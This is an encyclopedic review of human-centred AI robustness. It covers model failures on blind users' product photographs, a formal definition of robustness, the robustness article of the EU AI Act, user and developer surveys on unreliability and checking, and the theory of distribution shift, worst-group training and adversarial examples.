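# Human-centred AI robustness: user needs, technical limits and the gap between benchmarks and real use

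## What robustness means, and why people belong in the definition

In artificial intelligence (AI), robustness is the degree to which a system maintains its performance when specified conditions change. The change may be a blurred photograph, a new hospital scanner or an unusually worded customer request. Researchers study robustness mostly in machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program (the model) learns patterns from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such models often score very well in tests and then perform worse than expected in real use. Human-centred research on robustness examines this gap from the perspective of the people who use, build and depend on the systems.

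Many blind and low-vision people photograph packaged food, toiletries and household goods and ask an app what they are holding. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) tested four vision-language models, the kind of model behind such apps, which take in an image and return text: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B. They annotated and used 1,859 product photographs from VizWiz, a collection of pictures taken by blind people. The best model correctly identified 98% of the products in photographs without quality faults. Its accuracy fell to 75% on photographs with faults such as blur, bad framing or rotation, and to 69% on those with several faults. None of the four models fully and accurately named a can of chicken chowder, a cortisone cream or a box of cake mix, all of which sighted people can recognise from the same pictures.

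Newer models have since replaced these four, so the percentages describe the 2025 generation. The faults in the photographs are a normal part of using these tools. Garg and colleagues also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people, many of whom said that taking a good photograph was still the hardest part of the process, even with apps that give spoken or written guidance.

### The basic terms

Accuracy is the share of cases a system gets right. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as the annotated product photographs, that researchers use to compare systems. A model generalises if it does well on new cases of the same kind as those it learned from. Developers estimate this by setting aside a random part of their data, training the model on the rest, and scoring it on the part they set aside. The estimate holds as long as the cases in real use resemble the developers'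 data.

The data a system meets in use often differs from the data developers trained or tested it on. This difference is called a distribution shift. One would occur if a model trained on sharp, centred pictures from online shops were used in a blind person's kitchen. A natural perturbation is an unintended change to a single input, such as blur, noise, a typing error or a rewording. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, to make a model err. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) cites two incidents with Tesla's driving software that show the difference between natural and adversarial inputs. In one, the software mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. In the other, security researchers misled it with stickers they placed on the ground.

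Reliability is broader than robustness. It covers how dependably a system works in use, including whether it is consistent, fails in predictable ways, and limits the harm when it fails. An app that answers every blurred photograph with a request to try again is not robust to blur, since it still cannot name the product, but its user is better off than with an app that confidently names the wrong medicine. Philosophers of science also discuss this problem in terms of reliability. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, starts from models that are accurate under training conditions and then fail in "spectacular or unexpected ways" in real settings.

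### Stable in what, under which changes, and how stable

In ordinary speech a coffee machine can simply be robust. For a machine learning model the bare adjective tells a buyer almost nothing, because every model is stable under some changes and unstable under others. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, propose that anyone who makes the claim should specify four things. The target is whatever has to stay stable, usually the model's performance in use. The modifier is the thing that changes. The domain is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how far the target may move before the claim fails. Written out, a target T is robust to a modifier M, within a domain D and a tolerance α, if and only if

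d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D.

Here d measures the distance between two values of the target T, and do(M = m) means an intervention in which someone sets the modifier M to m and observes the effect on T.

The product photographs can illustrate the definition, with invented tolerances. The target is the best model's accuracy, which starts at 98%, and the modifier is the quality of the photograph. The domain contains two conditions, photographs with one fault and photographs with several. If a developer tolerates a loss of 5 percentage points, the model fails, because it loses 23 across all faulty photographs. If the developer tolerates 25 points, the model still fails, because it loses 29 on photographs with several faults and the definition gives every condition in the domain equal weight. If photographs with several faults are removed from the domain, the unchanged model passes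 at the 25-point tolerance.

According to Garg and colleagues, earlier work often treated poor photographs as edge cases, left them out of the analysis, or put them off to future studies, although they make up a significant share of the photographs blind people take. A claim of robustness that excludes these photographs can therefore be true but of no use to the people who take them.

The word "intervention" in the definition also affects how to interpret the 23-point drop. An ideal test would photograph the same can twice, once sharp and once blurred. Garg and colleagues compared different photographs, and the faulty ones may also have shown harder products. In their regression analysis, the models did worse both on faulty photographs and on certain content, such as the curved labels of cans and panels of nutrition facts. The drop may therefore reflect more than photo quality.

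Freiesleben and Grote use the example of a model that predicts COVID-19 from X-ray images. The data can shift by accident, through different lighting, a new camera or a change in the patient population, or because an attacker adds noise that no radiologist would notice. The model may also have relied on a shortcut, such as clinicians' handwritten notes on the training images, that is missing once it is deployed. People may also react to the model. If a hospital uses it to decide who gets treated first, high-risk patients or people who distrust algorithms may go elsewhere, so the model is used on a population it wasn't trained for. The modifier and the domain differ across these cases, but the target is always performance in use.

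The scheme has limits. No domain suits all purposes, since every model performs worse under some conditions. The right tolerance also depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote would set a much tighter one for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers. And because the definition measures change from a starting point, a bad model can count as robust. One that correctly named 40% of products from sharp photographs and 40% from blurred ones (invented figures) would meet any tolerance. Freiesleben and Grote therefore consider an analysis of robustness meaningful only if the model already generalises, meaning that it performs well enough under its training conditions. Most evaluations use accuracy or a similar score as the target, a choice that lacks a theoretical justification according to *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*.

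### What a decade of research covered

Few papers spell out all four elements. *A.I. Robustness*, a survey by Tocchetti and colleagues, maps how the field uses its terms and where its effort goes. In July 2022 the team ran 156 queries in four bibliographic databases, each joining a word for robustness, a word for AI and a context word such as "noise", "adversarial" or "human-in-the-loop". The searches returned about 100,000 papers. Removing duplicates left 45,400, and restricting the period to January 2012 onwards left 35,800. The team then went through the abstracts by hand, kept 1,800 papers, and filtered these further to the 560 they analysed. The preprint summarises 380 of the 560, and the later journal version around 370.

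They found the term "robustness" to be "ill-defined". The general definition they took from the literature describes robustness as insensitivity to miscalculations of a model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Yet most of the methods in their survey deal with altered inputs, which are a different modifier in Freiesleben and Grote's scheme. The meaning of "performance" also varied between papers, from accuracy to robustness, running time or precision.

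The research also concentrated on computer vision, with far fewer papers on language and other fields. One reason, Tocchetti and colleagues suggest, is that a small change is hard to define for some kinds of data, such as the numerical representations of words. Much of the work involved devising artificial attacks and testing defences against them, while natural perturbations, which are more likely to occur in practice, got little attention. Machine learning practitioners, who would have to apply these methods, were nearly absent from the papers. Many of the methods implicitly relied on people to label data, judge whether an altered text still looked realistic, or choose how strong a perturbation should be, but the papers seldom examined how well people can do these jobs or what help they would need.

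The survey probably understates how much research existed on professionals working with AI. The team did look for work on the human side, using search terms such as "human computation", "human knowledge" and "human interpretation". But they excluded papers whose content called for expertise in a particular domain, such as health care, where one would expect to find studies of this kind. The survey is best read as a record of the years 2012 to 2022, since the search ended some months before the release of ChatGPT. For the journal version, Tocchetti and colleagues added a short passage on generative models such as GPT-4, where in their view research was still centred on benchmarking.

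### Where people come in

Someone has to fill in each part of the four-part definition, and someone is affected by the result, even though the definition seems to describe only a machine.

People set the standard for a correct answer. A blurred photograph of a can of chowder counts as the same input as a sharp one because a person can still read the label. Without that judgement, there would be no correct answer to test the model against. Human judgement also determines which inputs the domain should include. Garg and colleagues cite an analysis by Davis and colleagues of 265 VizWiz photographs of medicine packages, of which only 46% were legible. For an illegible photograph, the best answer may be to ask for another one, and a test that requires the product's name forces the model to guess. People also decide which errors are acceptable. Common scoring methods compare a caption with a reference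 text, so a caption can pass as reasonable while leaving out critical information. Missing information, such as the brand or ingredients, was the error the survey respondents encountered most often. Whose judgement a test uses matters, because a sighted annotator may accept a caption that a person with an allergy cannot use.

People also use the system and must work with whatever it returns. More than half of the respondents stressed that they would use only AI, without human help, when privacy mattered most to them, so no sighted person would check the answer. Users cannot always catch the mistakes themselves. In an earlier experiment that Garg and colleagues describe, blind participants who tried a prototype food recogniser noticed only half of its errors, even after repeated attempts. The same error rate can therefore do more harm to blind users than to users who can see the packet. Freiesleben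 and Grote argue on theoretical grounds that analysing the model's performance may not be enough in medicine or criminal justice, because success depends on the interplay between the model and the person who decides. In their terms, the target should then be the performance of the two together.

Developers have to find and repair a system's weaknesses, so they must guess which changes it will meet in use. Tocchetti and colleagues point out that contracts and privacy rules may keep practitioners from seeing any data from actual use, and that a model's purpose can change after they have built it. People who understand the task can make up for some of this missing information, for example by noticing that a model gives right answers for reasons that make no sense.

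### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

EU law now uses the same vocabulary. A European Commission expert group had asked that trustworthy AI be lawful, ethical and robust, according to *Robustness and Trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026). The AI Act of 2024 makes robustness a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems, which covers certain listed uses, such as biometric identification, and AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Most of the requirement's wording, given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, fits the four-part scheme.

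| Element | Product-photograph example | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Share of products named correctly | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, in which a system must "perform consistently" |
| Modifier | Quality of the photograph | Errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment; attempts by outsiders to exploit weaknesses |
| Domain | One fault, or several | Open for errors and faults; several named types of attack |
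| Tolerance | 5 or 25 points (invented) | "Appropriate"; "as resilient as possible" |

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, match the article with the two branches of the technical literature. Paragraph 4 requires robustness against unintended causes, which correspond to natural perturbations and accidental shifts. Paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks under cybersecurity and explicitly mentions adversarial examples. An engineer who uses "robustness" to mean resistance to attack will therefore find the matching duty under "cybersecurity".

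The law is more explicit about people than most of the papers in the Milan and Delft survey. Paragraph 4 singles out errors that arise from a system's "interaction with natural persons or other systems", and requires organisational measures as well as technical ones. It also accepts backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. A backup protects the people who depend on a model without making the model less fragile, so the legal term is closer to what engineers would call reliability. Paragraph 4 also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs return as its inputs, but only for systems that keep learning after release. In the hospital example, the patients' reactions would shift the data even if the model did not keep learning.

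The Act is vague mainly about the domain and the tolerance. Nolte and colleagues note that it does not define "appropriate", "as resilient as possible" or consistent performance. They also note that it does not specify how to measure accuracy, what the lifecycle includes, or how duties on a whole system apply to the model inside it. Providers must declare their system's accuracy and the metric in the instructions for use, but Article 15 does not specify which data they should measure it on, and the best captioning model scored 98% or 69% depending on the data. Some of this vagueness is reasonable, since the right tolerance differs between uses. Legislators left the details to technical standards and asked the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

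Those standards came late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites this delay and the slow appointment of national authorities as the reasons for postponing the high-risk duties, including Article 15. The duties were generally due to start on 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which would normally include a model that reads X-rays. The wording of Article 15 did not change. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

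## What users and developers say they need

*What 81,000 people want from AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports on interviews about people's hopes and fears for AI. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its AI assistant, Claude, to take part. Over one week, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries. Among other things, the interviewer asked whether AI could develop in ways that would go against their vision or values. Software based on Claude sorted the answers into categories, and one answer could fall into several. Unreliability was the most common worry (26.7%), ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%).

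The category covers invented citations, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and checking that takes too much work for AI to be worth using. One American respondent wrote that an assistant which sounds sure but is often wrong creates a permanent "fact-check tax".

Anthropic also counted everyone who discussed a topic in substance at any point in the interview. By this broader count, 37% said that unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, while 22% said that AI helps them decide. Of the five pairs of benefits and harms in the analysis, this was the only one in which more people raised the harm. Of those who raised it, 79% had seen the problem first-hand. Nearly half of all lawyers had seen it first-hand, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of actual benefits for decisions. Evidently, many people still find AI useful enough to keep using it after it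 has misled them.

Unreliability was a common concern, but not necessarily a strong one. Respondents raised 2.3 concerns on average, and many mentioned unreliability alongside something else. Concern about jobs was a better predictor of a person's overall attitude to AI. The sample consists of active Claude users who accepted an invitation from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It was unlikely to include people who had given up on AI because of its mistakes, which could make unreliability look rarer than it is. Anthropic also notes that the interviewer asked for positive visions before concerns.

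### The cost of checking

Scientists have roughly quantified the work of checking AI outputs. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues' *AI in Science* (2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 active scientists in the United States and Britain, nearly half of whom used AI every day. The headline saving of nearly seven hours a week is the average among scientists who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026).

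Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), quotes Codreanu as saying that, of the scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time checking AI outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and three quarters.

About 44% of the scientists said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Even a model that proposed only sensible hypotheses would add to this backlog, because someone still has to run the experiments, so unreliable AI isn't the only cause. Checking outputs for errors takes additional work, and how much depends heavily on the field. Codreanu gives the example that formal rules can settle whether a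 mathematical proof is correct, whereas researchers have to make a protein and test it in a living system to check a prediction about its function. The same error rate therefore creates much more work in biology than in mathematics.

These are the scientists' own estimates. Hall notes that the team recruited them through online panels, so frequent AI users may be over-represented.

Usage records allow a partial comparison between what scientists say and what they do. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. They did so more often when a request called for more scientific expertise, which suggests that they focus on the harder cases. But the records can't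 confirm or refute what scientists say about checking, because they count a request for a smoother paragraph as a follow-up and omit checks made outside ChatGPT, such as looking up a citation in a library. The remaining two thirds of the outputs may have gone unchecked, or the scientists may have checked them elsewhere. All three researchers are also affiliated with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, so the company is studying its own customers.

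### How developers of agents limit the damage

Developers have more options than users because they can decide what a system is allowed to do. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, with tools such as databases or web services. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. Their main analysis covers the 86 responses about agents in production or being piloted. Every question was optional, so many of the percentages are based on only a few dozen answers.

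Most teams limited their agents' autonomy. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent carried out before a person intervened, 68% said ten or fewer. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had set the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that handles insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It can complete each task by itself but can't change the plan.

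People also did most of the checking. Of 31 respondents, 74% had experts, operators or end users judge whether outputs were correct, and 52% had a language model grade them. Many did both, and every interviewed team that used a model as a judge combined it with human review. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark for their agent, some because they worked in regulated fields without public data and others because their clients' requirements differed too much for a common test. These teams compared versions on live users, collected feedback and monitored the agent in use. Feedback could be slow, though. A programmer's agent gets it within minutes, when the code compiles or a test fails, but the insurance team might learn of an error only through a financial loss or a patient's delayed approval.

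Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main challenge in developing agents, but their survey only partly supports this. Of the 29 respondents who ranked five groups of problems, 11 (38%) put "core technical performance" first, and that group includes speed, scale and computing resources as well as reliability and robustness. The interviews are better evidence, because teams repeatedly described the same difficulties, such as test sets with too many gaps and errors that became more common as tasks grew more complex.

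The sample leans towards successful projects and the researchers' own professional networks. Research prototypes ran for many more steps than deployed agents, which is consistent with teams tightening the limits before release. Without a matched group of failed deployments, though, nobody can tell whether the limits helped the successful ones succeed. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as fixed, and models have improved considerably since 2025, so the typical number of steps may well have risen.

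Finding the right respondents is difficult. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) combined interviews with a survey of people who build agents for software engineering. The researchers discarded nine of the 89 submissions because the answers did not show that the respondent had built such an agent. Of the 80 they kept, 55 came through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies.

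### Security interviews and robustness practice

Researchers began asking companies about hostile inputs some years before agents became common. For the Microsoft study *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems (the paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28). Ten organisations said the attack that would hurt them most was poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. Only two chose adversarial examples, although much of the academic research at the time was about them. Many security analysts assumed the popular machine learning libraries were already hardened against attack.

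The Microsoft team deliberately left out distribution shift and natural corruptions, so their interviews can't show whether companies worried more about attackers or about ordinary changes in their data.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners. About 17% said someone had circumvented their AI systems, but only five of the incidents they described were clearly attacks on machine learning. Two of those five were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Six practitioners considered adversarial examples relevant but said they did not see them as a security issue. One suggested that the model might simply have fitted its training data too closely.

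Researchers treat attacks and accidental failures as separate fields, and Article 15 of the EU AI Act puts them in separate paragraphs, but the two often looked alike to the practitioners. A developer needs to know the cause to repair the model, but the person in the vehicle needs the model to interpret the road correctly whatever the cause.

The survey by Grosse and colleagues gives two reasons for caution about surveys in general. First, stated concern is partly a reaction to how alarming a description sounds. Respondents rated a made-up threat, a pattern in the training data that deletes the model after training, well below the real attacks, but some still reported high concern about it. Second, stated concern did not always match action. Respondents who had experienced a circumvention worked in organisations with more safeguards, such as fail-safe plans and incident response procedures,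 but did not report significantly more concern about any of the attacks.

A more recent study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, adds little. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a conference in 2023. Concern about attacks was linked to a background in security but, as they interpreted the results, not to one in machine learning. For work experience, the p-values (the probability of a link at least this strong arising by chance) were 0.035 for security and 0.056 for machine learning. Only the first is below the conventional threshold of 0.05, but with 12 people the difference between them means almost nothing. The agent developers whom Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 still put correct output ahead of security, and relied on restricting what the agent could do.

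In 2022 Tocchetti and colleagues called for a better understanding of how practitioners handle robustness, a subject almost missing from the papers they reviewed. At least one later study addresses it directly. *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (2025) aims to identify the most common robustness problems, the shortcomings of existing solutions, and what software engineers need to know about a model's behaviour. It also promotes its own solution, a protocol called ML-On-Rails, in which a model reports its results and errors using the numeric status codes that web servers use. One of the study's four research questions is how a standardised protocol can improve robustness, which assumes that it can. Direct research on the subject therefore doesn't yet provide a neutral picture of how companies test for changed conditions or what they do when a test fails.

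### Six needs

The answers suggest six needs: consistent results, predictable failures, a warning when the system is unsure, output that is easy to check, a way to recover from mistakes, and stability across updates. This list is an inference from answers to other questions, and no researcher showed it to respondents or asked them to rank it. The respondents were people who build AI or chose to use it. None of the studies included patients whose insurance approvals pass through an AI agent, and their priorities may differ.

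Most of the evidence that people want the same result each time comes from developers. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said they limit the number of steps an agent takes partly because it may plan the same task differently from one run to the next. Anthropic's category of unreliability doesn't separate inconsistent answers from wrong ones.

A machine learning engineer in the Microsoft interviews asked for predictable failures and warnings. The engineer did not expect any system to be immune to deception, but wanted to know its confidence levels, likely failure modes and worst possible outcome. A researcher in Anthropic's study had instead received a long series of answers that were "internally consistent, confident, and wrong in subtle but compounding ways". Two of the agent teams had a model score its confidence in each response and sent the low-confidence responses to experts.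 They also had people check a random sample of the high-confidence ones, which is sensible because a confidence score can be wrong. Each warning also leaves some work for a person to do.

The need for easy checking has the broadest support, from the hours scientists spent checking to the complaints of Claude users. How easy checking is depends on who does it. A sighted person can verify a product's name by glancing at the can, but the blind users in the study by Garg and colleagues could not.

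The clearest evidence on recovery comes from what developers build. Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access, so that a mistake could not change anything. One of these agents investigates faults in a running service and drafts a plan, which an engineer carries out. Three teams let their agents work in a sandbox, a copy or simulation isolated from the live system. Users of finished products have fewer ways to correct mistakes. A Brazilian employee told Anthropic's interviewer that they had to take photos to convince an AI it was wrong.

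Developers need their systems to keep working when the underlying model is updated, which is easy to overlook because newer models are usually better. They write their instructions, tests and surrounding code to suit how a particular model behaves, so even a more capable replacement can break an agent that worked. Pan and colleagues found teams running old models alongside new ones for this reason. Extra training on a company's own data makes the problem worse, since developers have to repeat it for each new version, and 14 of the 20 teams used models without any. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the modifier here is the model itself, so a customer can send the same request as the day before and get a worse answer.

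## What theory shows about changed and hostile inputs

Users want a system to work on the cases they will bring to it, but developers can test it only on cases they already have. Learning theory describes the gap between the two with probability distributions. Let P be the distribution behind the training and test data, and Q the distribution of the cases in use. Each case consists of an input X and its correct answer Y. A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to each answer of a model f, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected error is the average penalty:

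R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)] in testing, and R_Q(f) = E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)] in use.

A benchmark score estimates R_P, the expected error on the benchmark's data distribution, while users experience R_Q, the expected error on the distribution they encounter. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes R_Q as R_P plus a term for the change of distribution. Classical theory limits how far a measured score can be from R_P, but it does not limit this added term.

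That term can be large even if the model doesn't change. For example, suppose a camera system identifies obstacles correctly in 98% of daytime pictures and 70% of night-time ones. On a test set with 95% daytime pictures, its accuracy is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 70 = 96.6%. In a service where only 60% of the pictures are taken in daytime, it is 0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × 70 = 86.8%. The error rate almost quadruples, from 3.4% to 13.2%, only because the mix of pictures is different. Someone who works only at night gets 70% accuracy, which can't be inferred from either average.

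### Kinds of shift

Theorists classify shifts by the part of the distribution that changes. In the table, P(Y | X) is the probability of each answer given the input, and P(X | Y) is the probability of each input given the answer.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, P(X) | P(Y \| X) | More pictures come from night-time |
| Label shift | How common each answer is, P(Y) | P(X \| Y) | A disease becomes rarer |
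| Concept shift | The relation, P(Y \| X) | Sometimes the inputs | The same story is local news in one town and not in another |

The disease and news story examples come from *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates covariate shift with a model trained in daytime conditions and deployed at night.

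Label shift can mislead users even when accuracy doesn't fall. Suppose a screening model flags 90% of ill patients and clears 95% of healthy ones (invented figures). In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients are ill, 82% of its alarms are right. In a general practice where 2% are ill, only 27% are right, because healthy patients are now so numerous that false alarms outnumber true ones. Yet accuracy rises from 94% to 94.9%. A doctor who learned to trust the alarms in the clinic would be wrong to trust most of them in the practice.

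Under concept shift, the old data can lead to the wrong answer. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) examines such shifts in tabular data on topics such as income, where the same entries can have different outcomes in different places. Data from one place may then reveal little about another. Zhao warns that people often name a shift without checking whether the part they assume to be stable is stable.

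Some inputs in use may be of a kind that never occurs in the training data. Zhao gives a short proof that no training method can guarantee good results on such inputs without further assumptions. Suppose there are two worlds in which the correct yes-or-no answers are opposite on these inputs and the same on all others. Both worlds produce the same training data, so the method returns the same model in both. For each of these inputs, that model is wrong in one of the two worlds. Systems do often cope with unfamiliar inputs, but only because something connects the old inputs to the new ones. A pedestrian, for instance, has much the same shape at night as by day.

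Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that unfamiliar inputs also cause problems for the usual definition of concept shift, which compares the correct answers for the same input before and after the change. If the input never occurred before, there is no old answer to compare, and the measured shift can take any value. Chen and Xia instead match each new input mostly with nearby old ones and compare their answers. They then prove that the error in use is at most the training error plus one amount for the shift in inputs and another for concept shift. Estimating the second amount requires labelled cases from the new setting, which developers often lack before release and sometimes afterwards too.

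*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) includes a theorem showing that, even with similar inputs and a stable relation between inputs and correct outputs, an adapted model can, with high probability, be wrong more than half the time. The survey's guarantees also require that at least one of the models the method can choose from does well in both the original and the new setting.

### Why more of the same data may not help

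More data from P usually lowers R_P and makes its estimate more precise. The gap between R_P and R_Q can remain, because the model may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not everywhere. In Zhao's toy model, a core feature determines the right answer in every environment, while a shortcut agrees with the answer at a rate that depends on the environment. Suppose that rate is 95% in the hospitals that supplied the data and 50% in a new one (invented figures). A model that relies on the shortcut scores 95% in tests but does no better than chance in the new hospital.

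In principle, the 5% of training cases in which the shortcut fails could lead the model to use the core feature. But Delzer and Bender (2026) write in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* that neural networks tend to rely on simple features such as background textures and watermarks. They cite a pneumonia model that used hospital-specific markers on X-rays instead of the state of the lungs. If a shortcut never fails in the training data, adding more of the same data cannot show which feature is the right one, but a few cases from a hospital with different markers might.

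Sometimes the model that scores best on the test data is the wrong one for real use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The surgeons may have known things that the image does not show, so a model may need the ink to get the best possible test score. In use, however, the model should help with the diagnosis before anyone has drawn a mark.

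A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models with about equally good test scores. These models may behave differently on new kinds of input, so which behaviour users get depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that sets a network's starting values, among other things. If a failure comes from underspecification, models trained identically except for the seed should differ in how they fail, whereas they should share the same defect if it comes from a shortcut that works on the training data.

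D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different random seeds. On the ordinary test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and the ordinary scores did little to predict which copies would do better. But the drop shared by all copies, about 56 points, is far larger than the spread between them, so underspecification explains only a small part of this failure.

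The medical examples matter more for users. Ten models for diabetic eye disease differed only in the random start of their final training stage, but their performance varied more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the usual test set. The team also built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from largely interchangeable sets of genetic variants. All did about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a medical research database, but their results for non-British participants varied widely. The correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so a developer who picked the best predictor for British participants would have known very little about how well it worked for the others.

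These models date from 2020. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger language models trained with different seeds become more alike again late in training, while those of smaller ones never do. Agreement was weaker for rare words. Scale may therefore make the outcome less arbitrary, at least for common material. But seeds can still matter in large models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs (extra training for a particular purpose) on a model with 35 billion parameters that differed only in their seed. Their results varied by more than any change of data or method achieved. Because the ordinary scores varied too, this isn't a case of underspecification, which concerns models with equal scores.

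### Training for the worst-served group

Developers who know which kinds of case matter can change the goal of training. Standard training minimises the average loss. Worst-group optimisation, or group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the loss of the group that the model serves worst:

min over θ of { max over g of E_{P_g}[ℓ(f_θ(X), Y)] }.

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and P_g for the distribution of cases in group g. The average loss over any mixture of groups can't exceed the worst group's loss, so keeping that loss low limits the loss on every mixture. In the camera example, worst-group accuracy is 70%, so no mix of day and night can push the service's accuracy below that. Suppose retraining gave 94% by day and 88% by night (invented figures again). The test score would fall from 96.6% to 93.7%, so a developer who relied on it would keep the old model,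 even though retraining would raise accuracy in the service from 86.8% to 91.6%.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested the method on pictures of birds they had placed on land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. Standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group. The method raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9% on the birds but did not improve it on a set of celebrity portraits. A large network can fit every training example, and once its loss is close to zero in all groups, there is almost no loss left to reduce in the worst one. The method worked much better with strong regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly. With a heavy penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy on the birds rose to 84.6%, and average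 accuracy was 96.6%.

The formula takes the groups as given, so someone has to suspect that backgrounds matter and label every training example by group. The model doesn't need these labels once it is in use. Zhao points out that the method can't protect a group that is absent from the training data, and that a broad group can hide a subgroup the model serves badly. Delzer and Bender tested several correction methods with little data and strong shortcuts, as developers might face in medicine. Group labels are rarely available in practice, and the software they used to find groups automatically worked poorly when the minority was very small. The validation data also had too few minority cases for developers to choose reliably between versions of a model.

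Methods that need fewer labels only partly solve this. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that the methods it compares use group information to select the final model, even when they train without group labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reaches 89.8% worst-group accuracy on the bird pictures with a reference set of roughly 60 examples. It also has a version without group labels, which can do well if the validation data are representative of the test data, but a developer who expects a distribution shift can't assume they are.

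### Hostile inputs

An attacker searches for the most harmful change instead of waiting for one to occur. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express the contest between attacker and developer in one formula:

min over θ of E_P[ max over δ in S of ℓ(f_θ(X + δ), Y) ].

S is the perturbation set, the changes δ that the attacker may make, such as altering every pixel by up to a small amount. The attacker solves the inner problem by choosing the change that does the most damage, and the developer solves the outer problem by choosing parameters that keep that damage low. The correct answer Y stays the same after the change, which rests on a human judgement that no change in S alters what the picture shows.

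In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain why tiny changes to an input can greatly change a model's output. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score. A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker brightens the pixels with positive weights by 0.03 and darkens the others by 0.03, which is about eight of the 255 brightness steps in a digital picture. Each change raises the score, and together they raise it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3.

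If the model turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, a fall in the score from 1.5 to −1.5 lowers the probability from 82% to 18%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by only about 0.03. A system can therefore pass a test with random noise but fail against an attacker who changes each pixel by no more than the noise did.

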